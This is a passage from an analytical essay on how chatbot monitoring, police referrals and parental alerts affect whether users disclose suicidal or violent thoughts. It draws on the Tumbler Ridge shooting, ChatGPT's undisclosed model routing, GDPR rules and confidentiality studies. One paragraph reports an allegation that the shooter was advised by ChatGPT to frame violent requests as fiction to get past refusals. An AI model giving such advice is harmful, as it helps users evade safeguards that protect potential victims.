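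Edwards found no clear effect of discretionary laws on homicides, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule one out. If only mandatory laws raised homicides, that would be weak evidence that therapists' caution mattered more than patients' silence. Patients may care little whether a therapist must report a threat or is only allowed to, but therapists have much more reason to fear a lawsuit when reporting is mandatory. However, therapists under a mandatory duty also had more reason to warn patients about it at the start, which could have made those patients more guarded.

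It is also uncertain whether the laws caused the rise. Many states adopted them in the 1980s, when crack cocaine was driving up killings in American cities. Edwards had no good measure of crack use, so the study used drug-related deaths for the earlier years and federal cocaine arrests for the later ones. If crack hit states with new mandatory laws harder, the estimated effect of the laws could include some of the effect of crack.

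Edwards ran several checks for this kind of error. Mandatory duties did not appear to affect car theft, larceny or robbery, as they might have if crime were rising generally in the states that adopted them. Laws due to take effect two years later did not predict current homicides either. The estimated effect was also about seven percentage points larger for killings by someone other than a stranger, which fits a law about identifiable victims. These results make a general crime wave a less likely explanation, but they can't rule out a cause specific to murder, such as armed disputes between drug dealers.

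The size of the effect is also hard to believe. Edwards cites a British estimate that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides. If the same were true in America, killings by recent patients would have to rise by half to increase the total by 5%. People who avoided treatment because of the law could account for some of the extra killings, but this is still a large change for a rule that many patients may never have heard of.

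The estimate may also depend on how Edwards set up the analysis. *Tarasoff Duty to Warn Increases Homicide Rate by 9%, after Enactment* (Behar, 2010), a blog post about a January 2010 draft, gives a much higher figure. Researchers also disagree about which states had a mandatory duty. Edwards counted 33, while a 2002 review by Herbert and colleagues counted 27, partly because Edwards included states whose courts had only suggested that they would impose one. Edwards did get similar results when analysing those states separately.

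The study is serious evidence that a duty to report can backfire, but it is not strong enough to establish that these laws caused deaths. It is even weaker evidence about chatbots, because a violent patient who avoids a therapist misses professional treatment, while nobody has measured whether confiding in ChatGPT helps prevent violence.

### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed six people at the local secondary school before killing herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June without telling the police.

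OpenAI described that decision in its letter to the Canadian minister. Its software detected the account, and human reviewers considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to refer her to the police. They banned her but did not find "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral. CP24 (2026), a Toronto news channel, reported that the company confirmed staff had considered a referral. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* says that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and that the company's leaders decided against contacting the police, though some of the employees wanted to. Edelson is a plaintiffs' law firm, so it isn't a neutral source. British Columbia makes a similar allegation in its own lawsuit against OpenAI.

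The Royal Canadian Mounted Police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them only after the shooting, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police, DW reported. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

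In its letter of 26 February, OpenAI said that its criteria had become more flexible and that it would refer the same account if it were discovered today. The company had begun refining the criteria with outside experts "several months ago", so some of the change probably came before the shooting. It also promised to review the thresholds at which its software flags possible violence. In September, the province's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026).

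Concealment doesn't explain the missed warning in June 2025, because the shooter had written enough for the software to flag her and for staff to discuss calling the police. She may not have known a report was possible. OpenAI said in an August 2025 post, summarised by Gizmodo, that reviewers could report imminent threats to others, but that was two months after the ban.

OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who come back, but it discovered her second account only when the police released her name. The letter doesn't say when she opened that account or what she wrote there. She may have become more careful after the ban, or the system may have missed further signs. She could tell from the ban that OpenAI had noticed her, but nobody outside the company learned of the danger.

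She may also have given false reasons for some requests. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) describes a Mother Jones article alleging that she followed ChatGPT's advice to present violent material as fiction. The article doesn't describe its sources. Even if the allegation is true, she may have been trying to get answers that ChatGPT would otherwise refuse to give, not to avoid the police. The same false story can serve both purposes, so reviewers would struggle to tell which one a user had in mind.

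There is better evidence that she worried a person would report her. A US criminal complaint accuses a man of helping her prepare, partly through private messages that began in November 2025. According to the complaint, she asked him in January whether he would report her if she planned an attack on her old school, and he assured her he wouldn't. Trans Lifeline's callers ask a similar question before they open up, but here the assurance protected an attacker. The exchange doesn't show that she moved these conversations from ChatGPT to him, because they had known each other since 2023.

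### People who still disclose

Some people kept describing violent plans to ChatGPT after the shooting made police referrals international news. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), a South Korean news report, describes a 25-year-old Florida man who repeatedly told ChatGPT in March 2026 that he would kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI alerted the FBI, and local police arrested him. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. His lawyer said he had never owned the guns he claimed to have bought.

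A referral can lead to detention without a conviction, as it did for a farmer in Brazil. Rijo reports that the authorities accused him of using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. They held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and complains that OpenAI handed over the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies.

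These cases show that some people still voice threats after referrals have been publicized, but not how many others keep quiet because of the publicity. The two men may not have known about referrals, or may have been too angry or distressed to care.

### Where to set the threshold

The Tumbler Ridge attack is an argument for a lower threshold for reporting to the police. OpenAI had the warning and didn't pass it on. Under a more cautious rule, the police would have had the information and a chance to prevent the attack, though they might not have prevented it.

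A lower threshold for reporting users to the police can lead to more reports of real danger even if it makes many people hide their plans. Suppose that 100 users are planning attacks and 50 of them reveal enough to worry a reviewer. If the company reports 20% of those 50, the police hear about 10. If it lowers the threshold and reports 50%, they hear about 25. In this invented example, the lower threshold would find fewer attackers only if the number who reveal their plans fell below 20, a drop of more than 60%.

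The calculation looks less favourable once it includes people like the frightened father. Suppose the change also leads 1,000 people with violent thoughts to stop talking, and that continuing to talk would have kept 1.5% of them from hurting someone. That would mean 15 more attacks, enough to cancel the benefit of the 15 extra reports even if every report prevented an attack and no one planning an attack had gone quiet. This is roughly what Edwards thinks happened with therapy. Talking to a chatbot could prevent almost no attacks, or cause more than it prevents if the chatbot encourages users' anger.

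A lower threshold also means the police visit more people who pose no threat. Edelson quotes OpenAI's concern that officers who arrive unannounced can cause "distress" to a young person. Other users who hear about such visits could become afraid to talk.

The law review article *Tarasoff as a Duty to Treat* argues that therapists should be required to treat a dangerous patient or commit them to hospital, but not to warn the victim or call the police unless the law would punish anyone else for failing to do so. A chatbot company can refuse requests, suggest help, ban the account or tell someone outside the company. Because it can't treat or commit users, the decision about whether to call the police is harder to avoid.

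Users can't easily find out the threshold for reporting, either. OpenAI publishes a general standard of "imminent and credible" risk. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's blog post, says that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reported two conversations to the police within six weeks and had not published a threshold. Vagueness may deter some attackers, because they can't tell how much they can safely say. But the frightened father can't tell either, and he may have more reason to ask for help.

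OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027. Rijo notes that the company has not committed to publishing referral counts by country or the number of banned accounts. Those figures would be as hard to interpret as a count of flags, because researchers would also need to know how many referrals involved a real plan and whether people who later committed violence had used the service without revealing anything.

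## Would monitoring that users do not notice work better?

If people hide danger because they know someone may act on it, a company could try to keep them from noticing the monitoring. A father who has never heard of police referrals has no reason to fear one when he asks about his unwanted thoughts. A man planning an attack has no reason to choose his words carefully either.

### The case for staying out of sight

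With discreet monitoring, someone who has just managed to write that they want to die can keep talking without wondering who else will read it. They also don't find out which sentence caused concern, so they don't learn what to leave out or play down next time.

Monitoring that users do not notice also avoids alarming most of the people whom the software flags by mistake. In the invented example from earlier, only about 12% of a detector's flags were correct, so notifying everyone flagged would needlessly alarm more than seven people for each one who had disclosed a danger. If reviewers check the flags before anyone is notified, most people flagged by mistake never learn of it.

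A notice could especially harm people who already believe that someone is watching them. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and its sample conversations include a user who thinks aircraft are targeting them. A message about staff reviewing the chat might seem to confirm such a belief, but finding out later that staff had been reviewing it without notice might do the same.

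*Perceived Utility and Characterization of Personal Google Search Histories* asked 59 people who had attempted suicide about using search histories to detect risk. Of these, 68% thought it could be useful, 58% worried about accuracy, especially false alarms and their consequences, and 32% worried about privacy. One had no objection as long as a SWAT team did not come to the door. This suggests that many would accept detection they did not notice if the response were gentle, though they were judging a system that researchers had openly described to them.

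### Four arrangements

"Discreet" covers several arrangements that differ in what users can find out.

| Arrangement | What users can find out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Secret monitoring | Nothing, unless someone exposes it | NSA surveillance before the Snowden leaks |
| Policy-only monitoring | What the policy describes, if they read it | ChatGPT's safety summaries |
| Announced monitoring | That someone may be watching, as they talk | ChatGPT's warning that it may notify a Trusted Contact |
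| Silent monitoring with a visible response | That someone noticed, once a person acts | ChatGPT's alerts to parents |

Users can know about a safeguard without noticing when it is operating. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* stated in September 2025 that parents might be told about signs of serious risk, so a teenager could have read about the alerts beforehand. The software and reviewers still give no notice of their work until they contact a parent.

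Most chatbot companies disclose monitoring only in their policies. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, compared the policies and interfaces of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. All five companies reserved the right to have people read conversations, but only Gemini's interface warned users of this.

### How action gives monitoring away

If a company acts on what it detects, people will soon learn that it is watching. A teenager can work out why her mother is suddenly worried and tell her friends. When the police arrest someone over a chat, reporters and defence lawyers ask how the police got the chat. News of the Florida man's arrest reached South Korea, and the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits have drawn attention even to a case OpenAI did not report.

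Suppose that each police referral has a 1% chance of exposing a secret programme. After 200 referrals, the chance that the programme is still secret is about 13% (0.99²⁰⁰). OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, so a secret programme of that size would probably be exposed within three months. If the risk were only 0.1% per referral, the chance of staying secret for a year at the same pace would be about 45%. The 1% and 0.1% rates are invented, but they show why secrecy gets harder to keep as a company acts more often.

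A temporary secret could still be worthwhile if people disclosed much more while it lasted. Let d₀ be the share of at-risk users who disclose when they think nobody is watching, dₙ the share who disclose after an honest notice, and dₛ the share who disclose after a scandal. If the secret lasts for a fraction f of the period, secrecy produces more disclosures than notice when

f × d₀ + (1 − f) × dₛ > dₙ

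or, rearranged,

f > (dₙ − dₛ) / (d₀ − dₛ)

If, to use invented figures, 60% of users disclose risk when monitoring is secret, 54% when the company tells them about it, and 45% after a scandal exposes it, then secrecy produces more disclosures than notice only if it lasts for more than 60% of the period. If a scandal silences no more people than a notice would, even a short period of secrecy yields extra disclosures. The argument for secrecy therefore depends heavily on whether people react worse to discovering monitoring than to hearing about it from the company.

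There is little direct evidence on this. In *Understanding Public Attitudes Toward Researchers Using Social Media*, one participant said they would not have used social media if they had known researchers were reading posts. Dutch teenagers who felt that their parents were invading their privacy seemed to become more secretive. *The Risks of the 'Observer Effect' from Being Watched by AI* (Saha, 2025) describes a study in which some people who knew their social media was being monitored posted less and expressed fewer emotions. None of these studies compares people who discovered hidden monitoring with people who were openly told about it.

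Discovery of covert monitoring can also hurt people other than users. *The use of smart surveillance technologies for suicide prevention in public spaces* surveyed British professionals about tools such as cameras designed to detect people at risk. One respondent worried that covert surveillance would damage an organisation's reputation if it were discovered, and worried about bereaved relatives learning that someone had been monitoring their loved ones' deaths.

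### ChatGPT's silent model switching

In September 2025, ChatGPT users discovered a safeguard that had been running without any notice in their chats. OpenAI had announced on 2 September, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of "acute distress", to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Reasoning models spend longer on a problem before answering, and in OpenAI's tests they followed safety guidelines more consistently.

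On 27 September, a user on X published evidence that the switching had begun. Lex (2025) explains in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* that technical data accompanying ChatGPT's replies listed a model, gpt-5-chat-safety, that did not appear in OpenAI's documentation. Since August, users had also been able to see which model had written a reply by hovering over a button, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*. A post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, describes a reply labelled GPT-5 while the menu still showed GPT-4o. The writer also found that the tone often became more filtered and less spontaneous.

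In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded that OpenAI had started testing the system, that it switched models for single messages when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. Users therefore had to suspect a switch before they could confirm it.

Many paying customers objected that OpenAI had overridden their choice. In *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching*, Nield quotes one who complained of "silent overrides" and notes that users couldn't turn the system off. In *Complaints about secretly switching models*, a forum user who relied on GPT-4o for emotional support called a hidden switch to GPT-5 deceptive and disrespectful. The user was willing to accept GPT-5 but wanted to know which model was replying.

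Others objected to how many conversations the system affected. Lex found that expressions of affection and questions about the chatbot's persona could trigger a switch. A plain request to condense a reply went to the model the user had chosen, while a similar request that included praise and the persona's name went to the safety model. Lex complained that OpenAI was treating people who wrote such messages as potential crisis cases. Users flagged without good reason found out and resented it.

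Lex's evidence comes from 48 exchanges by one user, analysed with help from an AI model. The two requests to condense a reply were not a controlled test, because the router also uses the earlier conversation. Lex also overstates how secret the system was. OpenAI's post had mentioned "some sensitive conversations" and given acute distress only as an example, although The Decoder described Turley's wording as an extension of the original plan for acute distress. The switching was policy-only monitoring, and the policy was too vague for users to predict when they would be affected.

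On 3 October, OpenAI announced that an updated GPT-5 Instant handled signs of distress as well as its reasoning model did. When users had chosen a non-reasoning model, OpenAI would now send their sensitive messages to GPT-5 Instant for faster replies. It had already responded to the complaints with an explanation, but it did not add a notice to the chat, and ChatGPT would still name the model only when asked. In February 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT (*Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*), so most users could no longer choose the model at the centre of the dispute.

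### Complaints and changed disclosure

The backlash shows that some users were angry, but not that they stopped telling ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 X posts with the hashtag #keep4o, published between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 57,419 clear enough to classify, 7.91% were mainly about routing and other changes in the model's behavior, and 15.30% were about OpenAI's response and users' trust in it.

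These figures measure what a protest movement talked about, in posts from only 6,270 accounts. Many of the people posting were protesting against the removal of GPT-4o, which would have upset them even without any monitoring. Only 2.32% of the posts were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. That share may be low because few people were leaving, or because people who had quietly moved to another service had less reason to keep posting.

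*Large Language Lovers* (2026) comes closer to measuring a change in behaviour. Some of its participants, who had relationships with AI companions, changed their wording to avoid triggering safeguards, and at least one moved a companion to another service. So some users adapt when a safeguard interferes with something they value. But these people were trying to preserve a relationship, and someone in danger may behave differently.

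No published study seems to have measured disclosures of suicidal thoughts before and after users discovered the switching. OpenAI's 0.15% estimate came out a month after the discovery, so it can't serve as a baseline. The company could run the same detector on conversations from before and after the discovery. But it also removed and restored GPT-4o in August, which would complicate the comparison because users who confided in that model may have talked less for unrelated reasons.

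### Monitoring that only counts or changes replies

Monitoring can stay unnoticed for longer if nobody contacts the user or anyone else. OpenAI uses real conversations to estimate how often ChatGPT responds badly to people at risk. It estimates that its safeguards and an improved model reduced replies that fell short of its standards on suicide and self-harm by 65%. Such measurements can improve replies for everyone who confides in ChatGPT later, but they don't get help to someone in danger now.

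Quietly improving the reply can help the user during the conversation. In the earlier worked example, alerting relatives helped 32.4 people but reduced disclosures by 195. If a better reply helped 7% of the 480 people originally flagged, instead of 5%, it would help 33.6 people without reducing disclosures, as long as users didn't notice or didn't mind. It would still not be enough for someone who needed an ambulance.

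A safeguard that makes a chatbot more cautious could also make its replies sound generic, which could put users off talking even if they never learn why the replies changed. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 81.2% of participants had received generic or repetitive replies from a chatbot, and receiving them more often was associated with worse reported outcomes (correlation 0.37). This doesn't prove that the replies caused harm.

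Changes to replies are harder to notice than a call to a parent, but they can happen far more often. NPR estimates that about 1.35 million people a week write explicitly about suicide to ChatGPT. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of noticing a change and proving it publicly, the chance that nobody did would be about 26% after one week and less than 1% after four. People who confide in a chatbot most may also notice changes soonest, because they know how it usually sounds.

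Switching a user to a different model without telling them can leave traces that other people could find. Chen (2026), in *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata*, used 1.7 million real chatbot requests to study routers, which are programs that choose which model answers. One router sent requests about harassment and self-harm to the stronger model 19 percentage points less often than other requests of similar length. At least six of the eleven business systems Chen examined can record which model a person's request went to without storing the text.

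Chen found that 20 of these records were enough to distinguish people who often asked medical questions from people who asked none, with moderate accuracy (0.71, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Chen did not test ChatGPT's router. But if a router sends distressed users to a particular model, the record of that choice could reveal a crisis more directly. If an employee confided in a chatbot at work, an administrator might then learn of the crisis without reading the conversation.

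### Consent, publicity and emergencies

A person who talks to a chatbot about a divorce has agreed to a conversation, but not necessarily to an assessment of whether they are dangerous. They can't consent to monitoring they don't know about, and a sentence in a policy they never read is weak consent at best. Participants in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues wanted both detection and openness, rating a chatbot's ability to detect a crisis at 4.16 on a five-point scale and its honesty about the limits of privacy at 4.34.

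Who does the monitoring also matters. *Public Opinions on Using Social Media Content to Identify Users With Depression* surveyed people about analysing Facebook posts for signs of depression. Respondents saw possible benefits but, on balance, did not agree that these outweighed the risk to privacy. They were less comfortable with a person reading the posts than with an algorithm analysing them. If comfort is the standard, monitoring that users do not notice is harder to justify when a person does it than when a classifier does.

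Another objection draws on Immanuel Kant's argument in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that actions affecting other people's rights are unjust if the principle behind them can't be made public. A monitoring policy that works only if users don't know about it fails this test. The test doesn't require a company to reveal every detail, however. A company can say openly that it looks for signs of suicide without listing the phrases that trigger a review, just as a town can approve unmarked police cars in public without publishing where they will be.

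Defenders of covert monitoring can reply that emergencies justify exceptions. Doctors treat unconscious patients without asking, and a woman whose former boyfriend is planning to kill her has a strong claim to protection, whatever he agreed to. This is a good argument for acting without permission once someone is in danger, but a weaker one for hiding the monitoring beforehand, when the company has time to tell everyone that it might act.

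TheJustification that defenders of covert monitoring can best offer is that people hide risk when told beforehand that they are being monitored. Crisis lines that trace calls face the same dilemma. The argument would be serious if a notice kept many people in danger from disclosing it and the monitoring could stay secret. But we don't know how many people would stay silent or how much harm later discovery would do, and a company would be taking that risk on behalf of users who had no say in it.

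Telling users afterwards would reduce the secrecy without interrupting them at the worst moment. Christakis recommends that, where feasible, companies notify users when they escalate a conversation for review, or let users see a log of who has had access. A company could delay the notice if sending it might endanger a threatened person. But a user who learned that a reviewer had read one conversation might be more guarded in the next.

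### What European law permits

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) leaves very little room for a chatbot company to secretly monitor people in the EU, and it also covers foreign companies that offer services to them. Under Article 13, a company that collects personal data from someone must tell them at that time why it is using the data, on what legal basis, who will receive it and how long it will keep it. The article's only exception is for information the person already has. Article 12 requires the explanation to be concise, easy to find and in plain language, especially for children.

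Article 14, which covers data that didn't come from the person concerned, is more flexible. It lets a company withhold this information if providing it would seriously impair the purpose of using the data. A company might argue that Article 14 covers a user's risk score because the company created the score itself. But it would still have to explain what it does with the messages behind the score, because those came from the user.

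The GDPR also has a narrow emergency exception. Messages about suicidal thoughts reveal information about a person's health, which Article 9 generally forbids companies to process without explicit consent or another listed justification. One justification is protecting someone's life when the person concerned is physically or legally unable to consent. That could apply to a user who stops responding during a suicide attempt, but it is poorly suited to software that continuously scans everyone's chats. Even when the exception removes the need for consent, companies must still inform people.

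Article 23 allows EU or national legislation to restrict these duties where necessary and proportionate, for example to prevent crime or protect other people's rights. Parliaments could therefore authorise some undisclosed monitoring, but a company can't exempt itself. A company that publishes only totals must still follow the rules, because the GDPR covers the analysis of identifiable chats even when the resulting statistics are truly anonymous and fall outside it.

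The transparency rules don't require a company to interrupt a conversation each time its software flags a message. Policy-only monitoring can meet them if the explanation is clear and easy to find, though the company also needs a legal basis for the monitoring itself. Users can ask for a copy of their personal data under Article 15 and have errors corrected under Article 16. Those rights could matter for ChatGPT's safety summaries, which averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in OpenAI's own evaluations. Some summaries probably contain mistakes, but users who don't know the summaries exist are unlikely to ask for corrections.

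## Which visible safeguards cost the least disclosure?

A company that has to tell users about its monitoring can still make the consequences less frightening. In the inequality B > p × C, it can lower p, the chance of an unwanted consequence, or C, the harm that consequence would do. Most people fear several consequences, each with its own p and C. The figures below are invented and describe an adult deciding whether to tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts.

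| Feared consequence | Chance, in the user's estimate | Harm | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scripted crisis message | 90% | 1 | 0.9 |
| A text to a relative | 10% | 40 | 4 |
| A police visit | 4% | 200 | 8 |

The losses add up to 12.9, so if the benefit of talking, B, is 10, this person says nothing. If the company ruled out calling the police over self-harm, the total would fall to 4.9. If it texted relatives only with the user's permission, the total would be 8.9. If police visits really followed only 0.5% of disclosures and the user found this out, the total would be 5.9. Any one of these changes would get the person talking without hiding the monitoring, but only if they heard about the change and believed it.

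### Explaining the limits of confidentiality

Doctors faced this problem long before chatbot companies did. *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (1997) describes a randomised trial with 562 students at three suburban high schools in California. Each student listened to a recording of a visit to a doctor, who promised complete confidentiality, promised confidentiality with exceptions, or didn't mention confidentiality. The students then answered an anonymous questionnaire about how they would behave with that doctor.

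Among students who heard no promise, 39% were willing to disclose sensitive information about sexuality, substance use and mental health, compared with 46.5% of those who heard either promise. The share who would return for another visit was 53% with no promise, 62% with the promise that had exceptions and 72% with the complete one.

So the doctor who admitted to exceptions lost some students compared with the doctor who promised everything, but seems to have done better than the doctor who said nothing. The nine-point advantage over saying nothing is uncertain, with a simple 95% confidence interval of about −1 to 19. Still, the students don't seem to have taken silence as a promise, and chatbot users who see no notice may not either. The 46.5% combines both promises, so we can't tell from it whether the promise with exceptions made students more willing to disclose. If it had no effect,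 about 54% of those who heard the complete promise must have been willing.

Nowell and Spruill (1993), in *If It's Not Absolutely Confidential, Will Information Be Disclosed?*, also found that people offered absolute confidentiality in therapy were more willing to disclose than people told about its limits. But those given a detailed account of the limits were no less willing than those given a brief one. A company that mentions exceptions may therefore lose little disclosure by explaining them in detail, though failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none.

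A good explanation might recover some of the lost disclosure. In one experiment, 133 American veterans watched a video of a clinician going through informed consent. Some saw the usual version, while others also received information meant to give them a more realistic idea of what happens after someone discloses suicidal thoughts. This second group was less hesitant to disclose suicidal thoughts and access to firearms, and trusted the clinician more. The result is what the model predicts if people overestimate p, and it supports the recommendation in *It is never okay to talk about suicide* that therapists explain clearly what leads to hospitalisation.

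These experiments all measured what people said they would do with an imaginary doctor or therapist, so the effects on real disclosures could be smaller or larger. They suggest that people disclose the most when promised complete confidentiality, but a company whose staff may read chats can't honestly promise that. Telling users specifically what happens, and how often, seems a better substitute than a vague warning.

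### Smaller steps and the user's permission

A chatbot using graded responses starts with the mildest one that fits the danger. It might reply supportively and ask how immediate the danger is, then offer a crisis line or help with contacting someone. The company would alert another person only if the danger were serious and these steps had failed. This should preserve disclosure by people with mild or long-standing suicidal thoughts, who don't want every mention treated as an emergency. This approach may fail someone whose danger rises quickly or who leaves after the first reply. The main chatbot evidence is the survey of preferences about crisis responses, which didn't measure disclosure.

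Asking direct questions is a useful early step. *Exploring Adolescent Experiences with Disclosing Self‑Injurious Thoughts and Behaviors Across Settings* (Fox, Bettis and colleagues, 2021) surveyed more than 1,000 Americans aged 13 to 17 who had been in mental health treatment and had a history of self-harm or suicidal thoughts. The teenagers were more likely to have told a doctor or therapist about these things if the professional had asked directly. But depending on the behaviour, 17% to 36% had not told a mental health professional even when asked.

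Fox and colleagues suggest giving every young patient information about suicide and crisis lines, so that it also reaches those who will not disclose. A chatbot company could keep the same information permanently in a menu. Users could then find help without typing anything for a monitor to detect, so this safeguard should not reduce disclosure. But it would not help users who never open the menu.

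If the company wants to involve someone else, it can ask the user first. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Fox and colleagues, who asked the teenagers whether a therapist had ever told their parents about self-harm or suicidal thoughts, and if so, how.

| What therapists had done | Teenagers | Later disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Only told parents without permission, or forced the teenager to tell them | 64 | Most likely to hide or lie afterwards, and least likely to expect to tell a therapist in future |
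| Only told parents with permission, or helped the teenager to tell them | 155 | Many reported becoming more open in therapy |
| Both | 456 | Hid or lied more than those whose parents were never told, but were about as likely to expect to disclose in future |
| Neither | 103 | Comparison group |

This pattern fits the idea that people mind losing control as well as privacy. But therapists probably find it harder to get permission when a teenager is in great danger or has a hostile family, and these teenagers might have become more secretive anyway. The answers also depend on memory, and about 95% of respondents who reported their sex at birth were female.

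The weakness of asking permission is that someone can refuse and then die. A company could make an exception for immediate danger, but that would bring back some of the fear. Suppose the adult in the first table expects a 1% chance, rather than 10%, that the company will text a relative without permission. The expected loss from such texts falls from 4 to 0.4, so a narrow exception would keep most of the benefit. ChatGPT users who rated data-sharing scenarios treated consent as important, which also favours asking first, though none of them was refusing help in a crisis.

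### Who receives the alert

Users who choose a contact in advance can decide while calm who should hear about a crisis. Someone who would dread a call to their mother but accept one to their sister should then still be willing to disclose risk. Users could also agree with the contact on what an alert means. One young adult in focus groups run by Ghosh and colleagues thought a safety plan (a list of coping steps and people to contact) would be easier to use if their "crisis people" already knew what being contacted meant, because that would spare the participant the stress of explaining. A sister who has agreed to phone first is less frightening than one who might call an ambulance, so the agreement lowers C.

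People with nobody they trust can't name a trusted contact, and many who turn to AI for emotional support are in that position. The safeguard can also go wrong if the user has fallen out with the contact, so the company should occasionally remind users to check whom they have named. We don't know whether people disclose more or less after signing up for OpenAI's Trusted Contact.

Teenagers whose accounts send alerts to a parent have less choice. In the earlier example, a text to a relative had a harm of 40. If a teenager puts the harm of a text to a parent at 100, a 10% chance of one is an expected harm of 10. Adding the 0.9 for the crisis message gives 10.9, which is more than the benefit of talking, even if the police are never involved.

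Some evidence suggests that the real effect can be large. *Observational research with adolescents* (Ruiz-Canela, Lopez-del Burgo and colleagues, 2013) describes a study of 12- to 17-year-olds in which 8% reported suicidal thoughts when researchers promised confidentiality, but only 1% did when researchers said they would share the information with parents. Fox and colleagues describe what appears to be the same result, from *Truth and consequences* (Lothen-Kline, Howard and colleagues, 2003), as teenagers being 7% less likely to disclose. But a fall from 8% to 1% is seven percentage points, which makes disclosure about 88% less likely.

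If disclosure to a chatbot fell that much, alerts would have to help eight times as large a share of the teenagers who still disclosed to make up for the loss. The fall would probably be smaller, because a chatbot offers teenagers a conversation, which gives them more reason to disclose than a research questionnaire does. If the researchers did not assign teenagers to the groups at random, some of the difference could also come from who was in each group. Still, the study is the most direct evidence here that warning teenagers that their parents may be told can keep them from disclosing, and it concerns suicidal thoughts.

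In the survey by Fox and colleagues, the most common reason for not being honest with both therapists and paediatricians was fear that they would tell a parent. According to a research summary in NEJM Clinician, American boys who cited worries about confidentiality as a reason for not seeking health care had higher rates of suicidal ideation and suicide attempts than other boys. Parental alerts may therefore drive away some of the teenagers who most need help. Telling parents about suicidal thoughts may also increase the risk when the home has caused the distress, Ruiz-Canela and colleagues warn.

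Alerting parents can help because they can often act the same evening, by staying with their child or taking them to a doctor. A company could keep much of this benefit and give teenagers more control by telling them before it sends an alert, showing them the message and offering to help them speak to their parents first. It could also let families agree on another adult to alert, such as an aunt or a school counsellor. Fox and colleagues found that teenagers most often told their friends, but a 15-year-old friend shouldn't be the one to receive an emergency alert.

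No published chatbot study shows how many teenagers hide suicidal thoughts because of these alerts.

### Narrow triggers, published rates and the police

People seem to care how much gets reported, not just whether confidentiality has exceptions. Kremer and Gesten (1998), in *Confidentiality Limits of Managed Care and Clients’ Willingness to Self-Disclose*, compared the usual limits of confidentiality in therapy with the reporting requirements of managed care, an American arrangement in which insurers oversee treatment. Clients and potential clients were less willing to disclose under managed care. Unlike emergency intervention, reporting to insurers can affect clients who are in no danger. Chatbot users may likewise be less willing to disclose if staff routinely read sensitive chats, even if alerts are rare.

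This is an argument for narrow triggers, which the company should also publish. It could say, for example, that it contacts a named person only when a trained reviewer believes the user may soon attempt suicide. Someone who has dark thoughts but doesn't intend to act on them would then have less to fear, as would a novelist writing about suicide. The rule would miss people in serious danger who only hint at it, and people who know the rule could understate their danger to avoid triggering it. Keeping the software's trigger phrases private would make this somewhat harder. None of the chatbot research covered so far has tested whether people disclose more under a narrow published rule.

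Users can't tell from a published rule how often the company acts on it, so the company should also publish rates. As the Trevor Project's figures showed, a rate that divides interventions by all conversations is misleading for someone who wants to talk about a suicide plan. To use invented numbers, the company might more usefully report that of 100,000 users who wrote explicitly about suicide, staff read the chats of 20,000 and alerted a contact for 600. Users would then know that they had a 20% chance of a stranger reading their words but only a 0.6% chance of an alert.

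Such a report should help people who overestimate the danger of disclosing, as the veterans' experiment suggests. It would discourage anyone who had wrongly assumed that nobody reads the chats, but they are entitled to know the truth. It may do little for someone who has just read a frightening news story. Publishing rates for threats to others needs more care, because a very low rate could encourage someone planning an attack. Users can't work out their own chances of being referred to the police from OpenAI's published total.

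Users who fear the police may need a firmer assurance than a low referral rate. A company could have one team for self-harm, with no power to refer cases to the police, and another for threats to other people. People for whom a police visit would be the worst outcome, including many of the trans callers surveyed about crisis lines, should then keep disclosing. Some fear would remain even without the police. In *The Impact of Varying Levels of Confidentiality on Disclosure of Suicidal Thoughts*, National Guard members reported fewer suicidal thoughts when their answers could lead to a referral, even though the referral was only to mental health professionals.

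The separation is hardest to maintain when someone is a danger to both themselves and others, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter was. Staff on the self-harm team would need to pass on any serious threat against another person, and users would need to know this in advance. Someone who has already begun a suicide attempt may also need an ambulance, and in some places the police come with it. OpenAI's stated practice is fairly close to this separation, but there is no evidence on whether users know that or whether knowing it makes them more open.

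### When a user asks "will you report me?"

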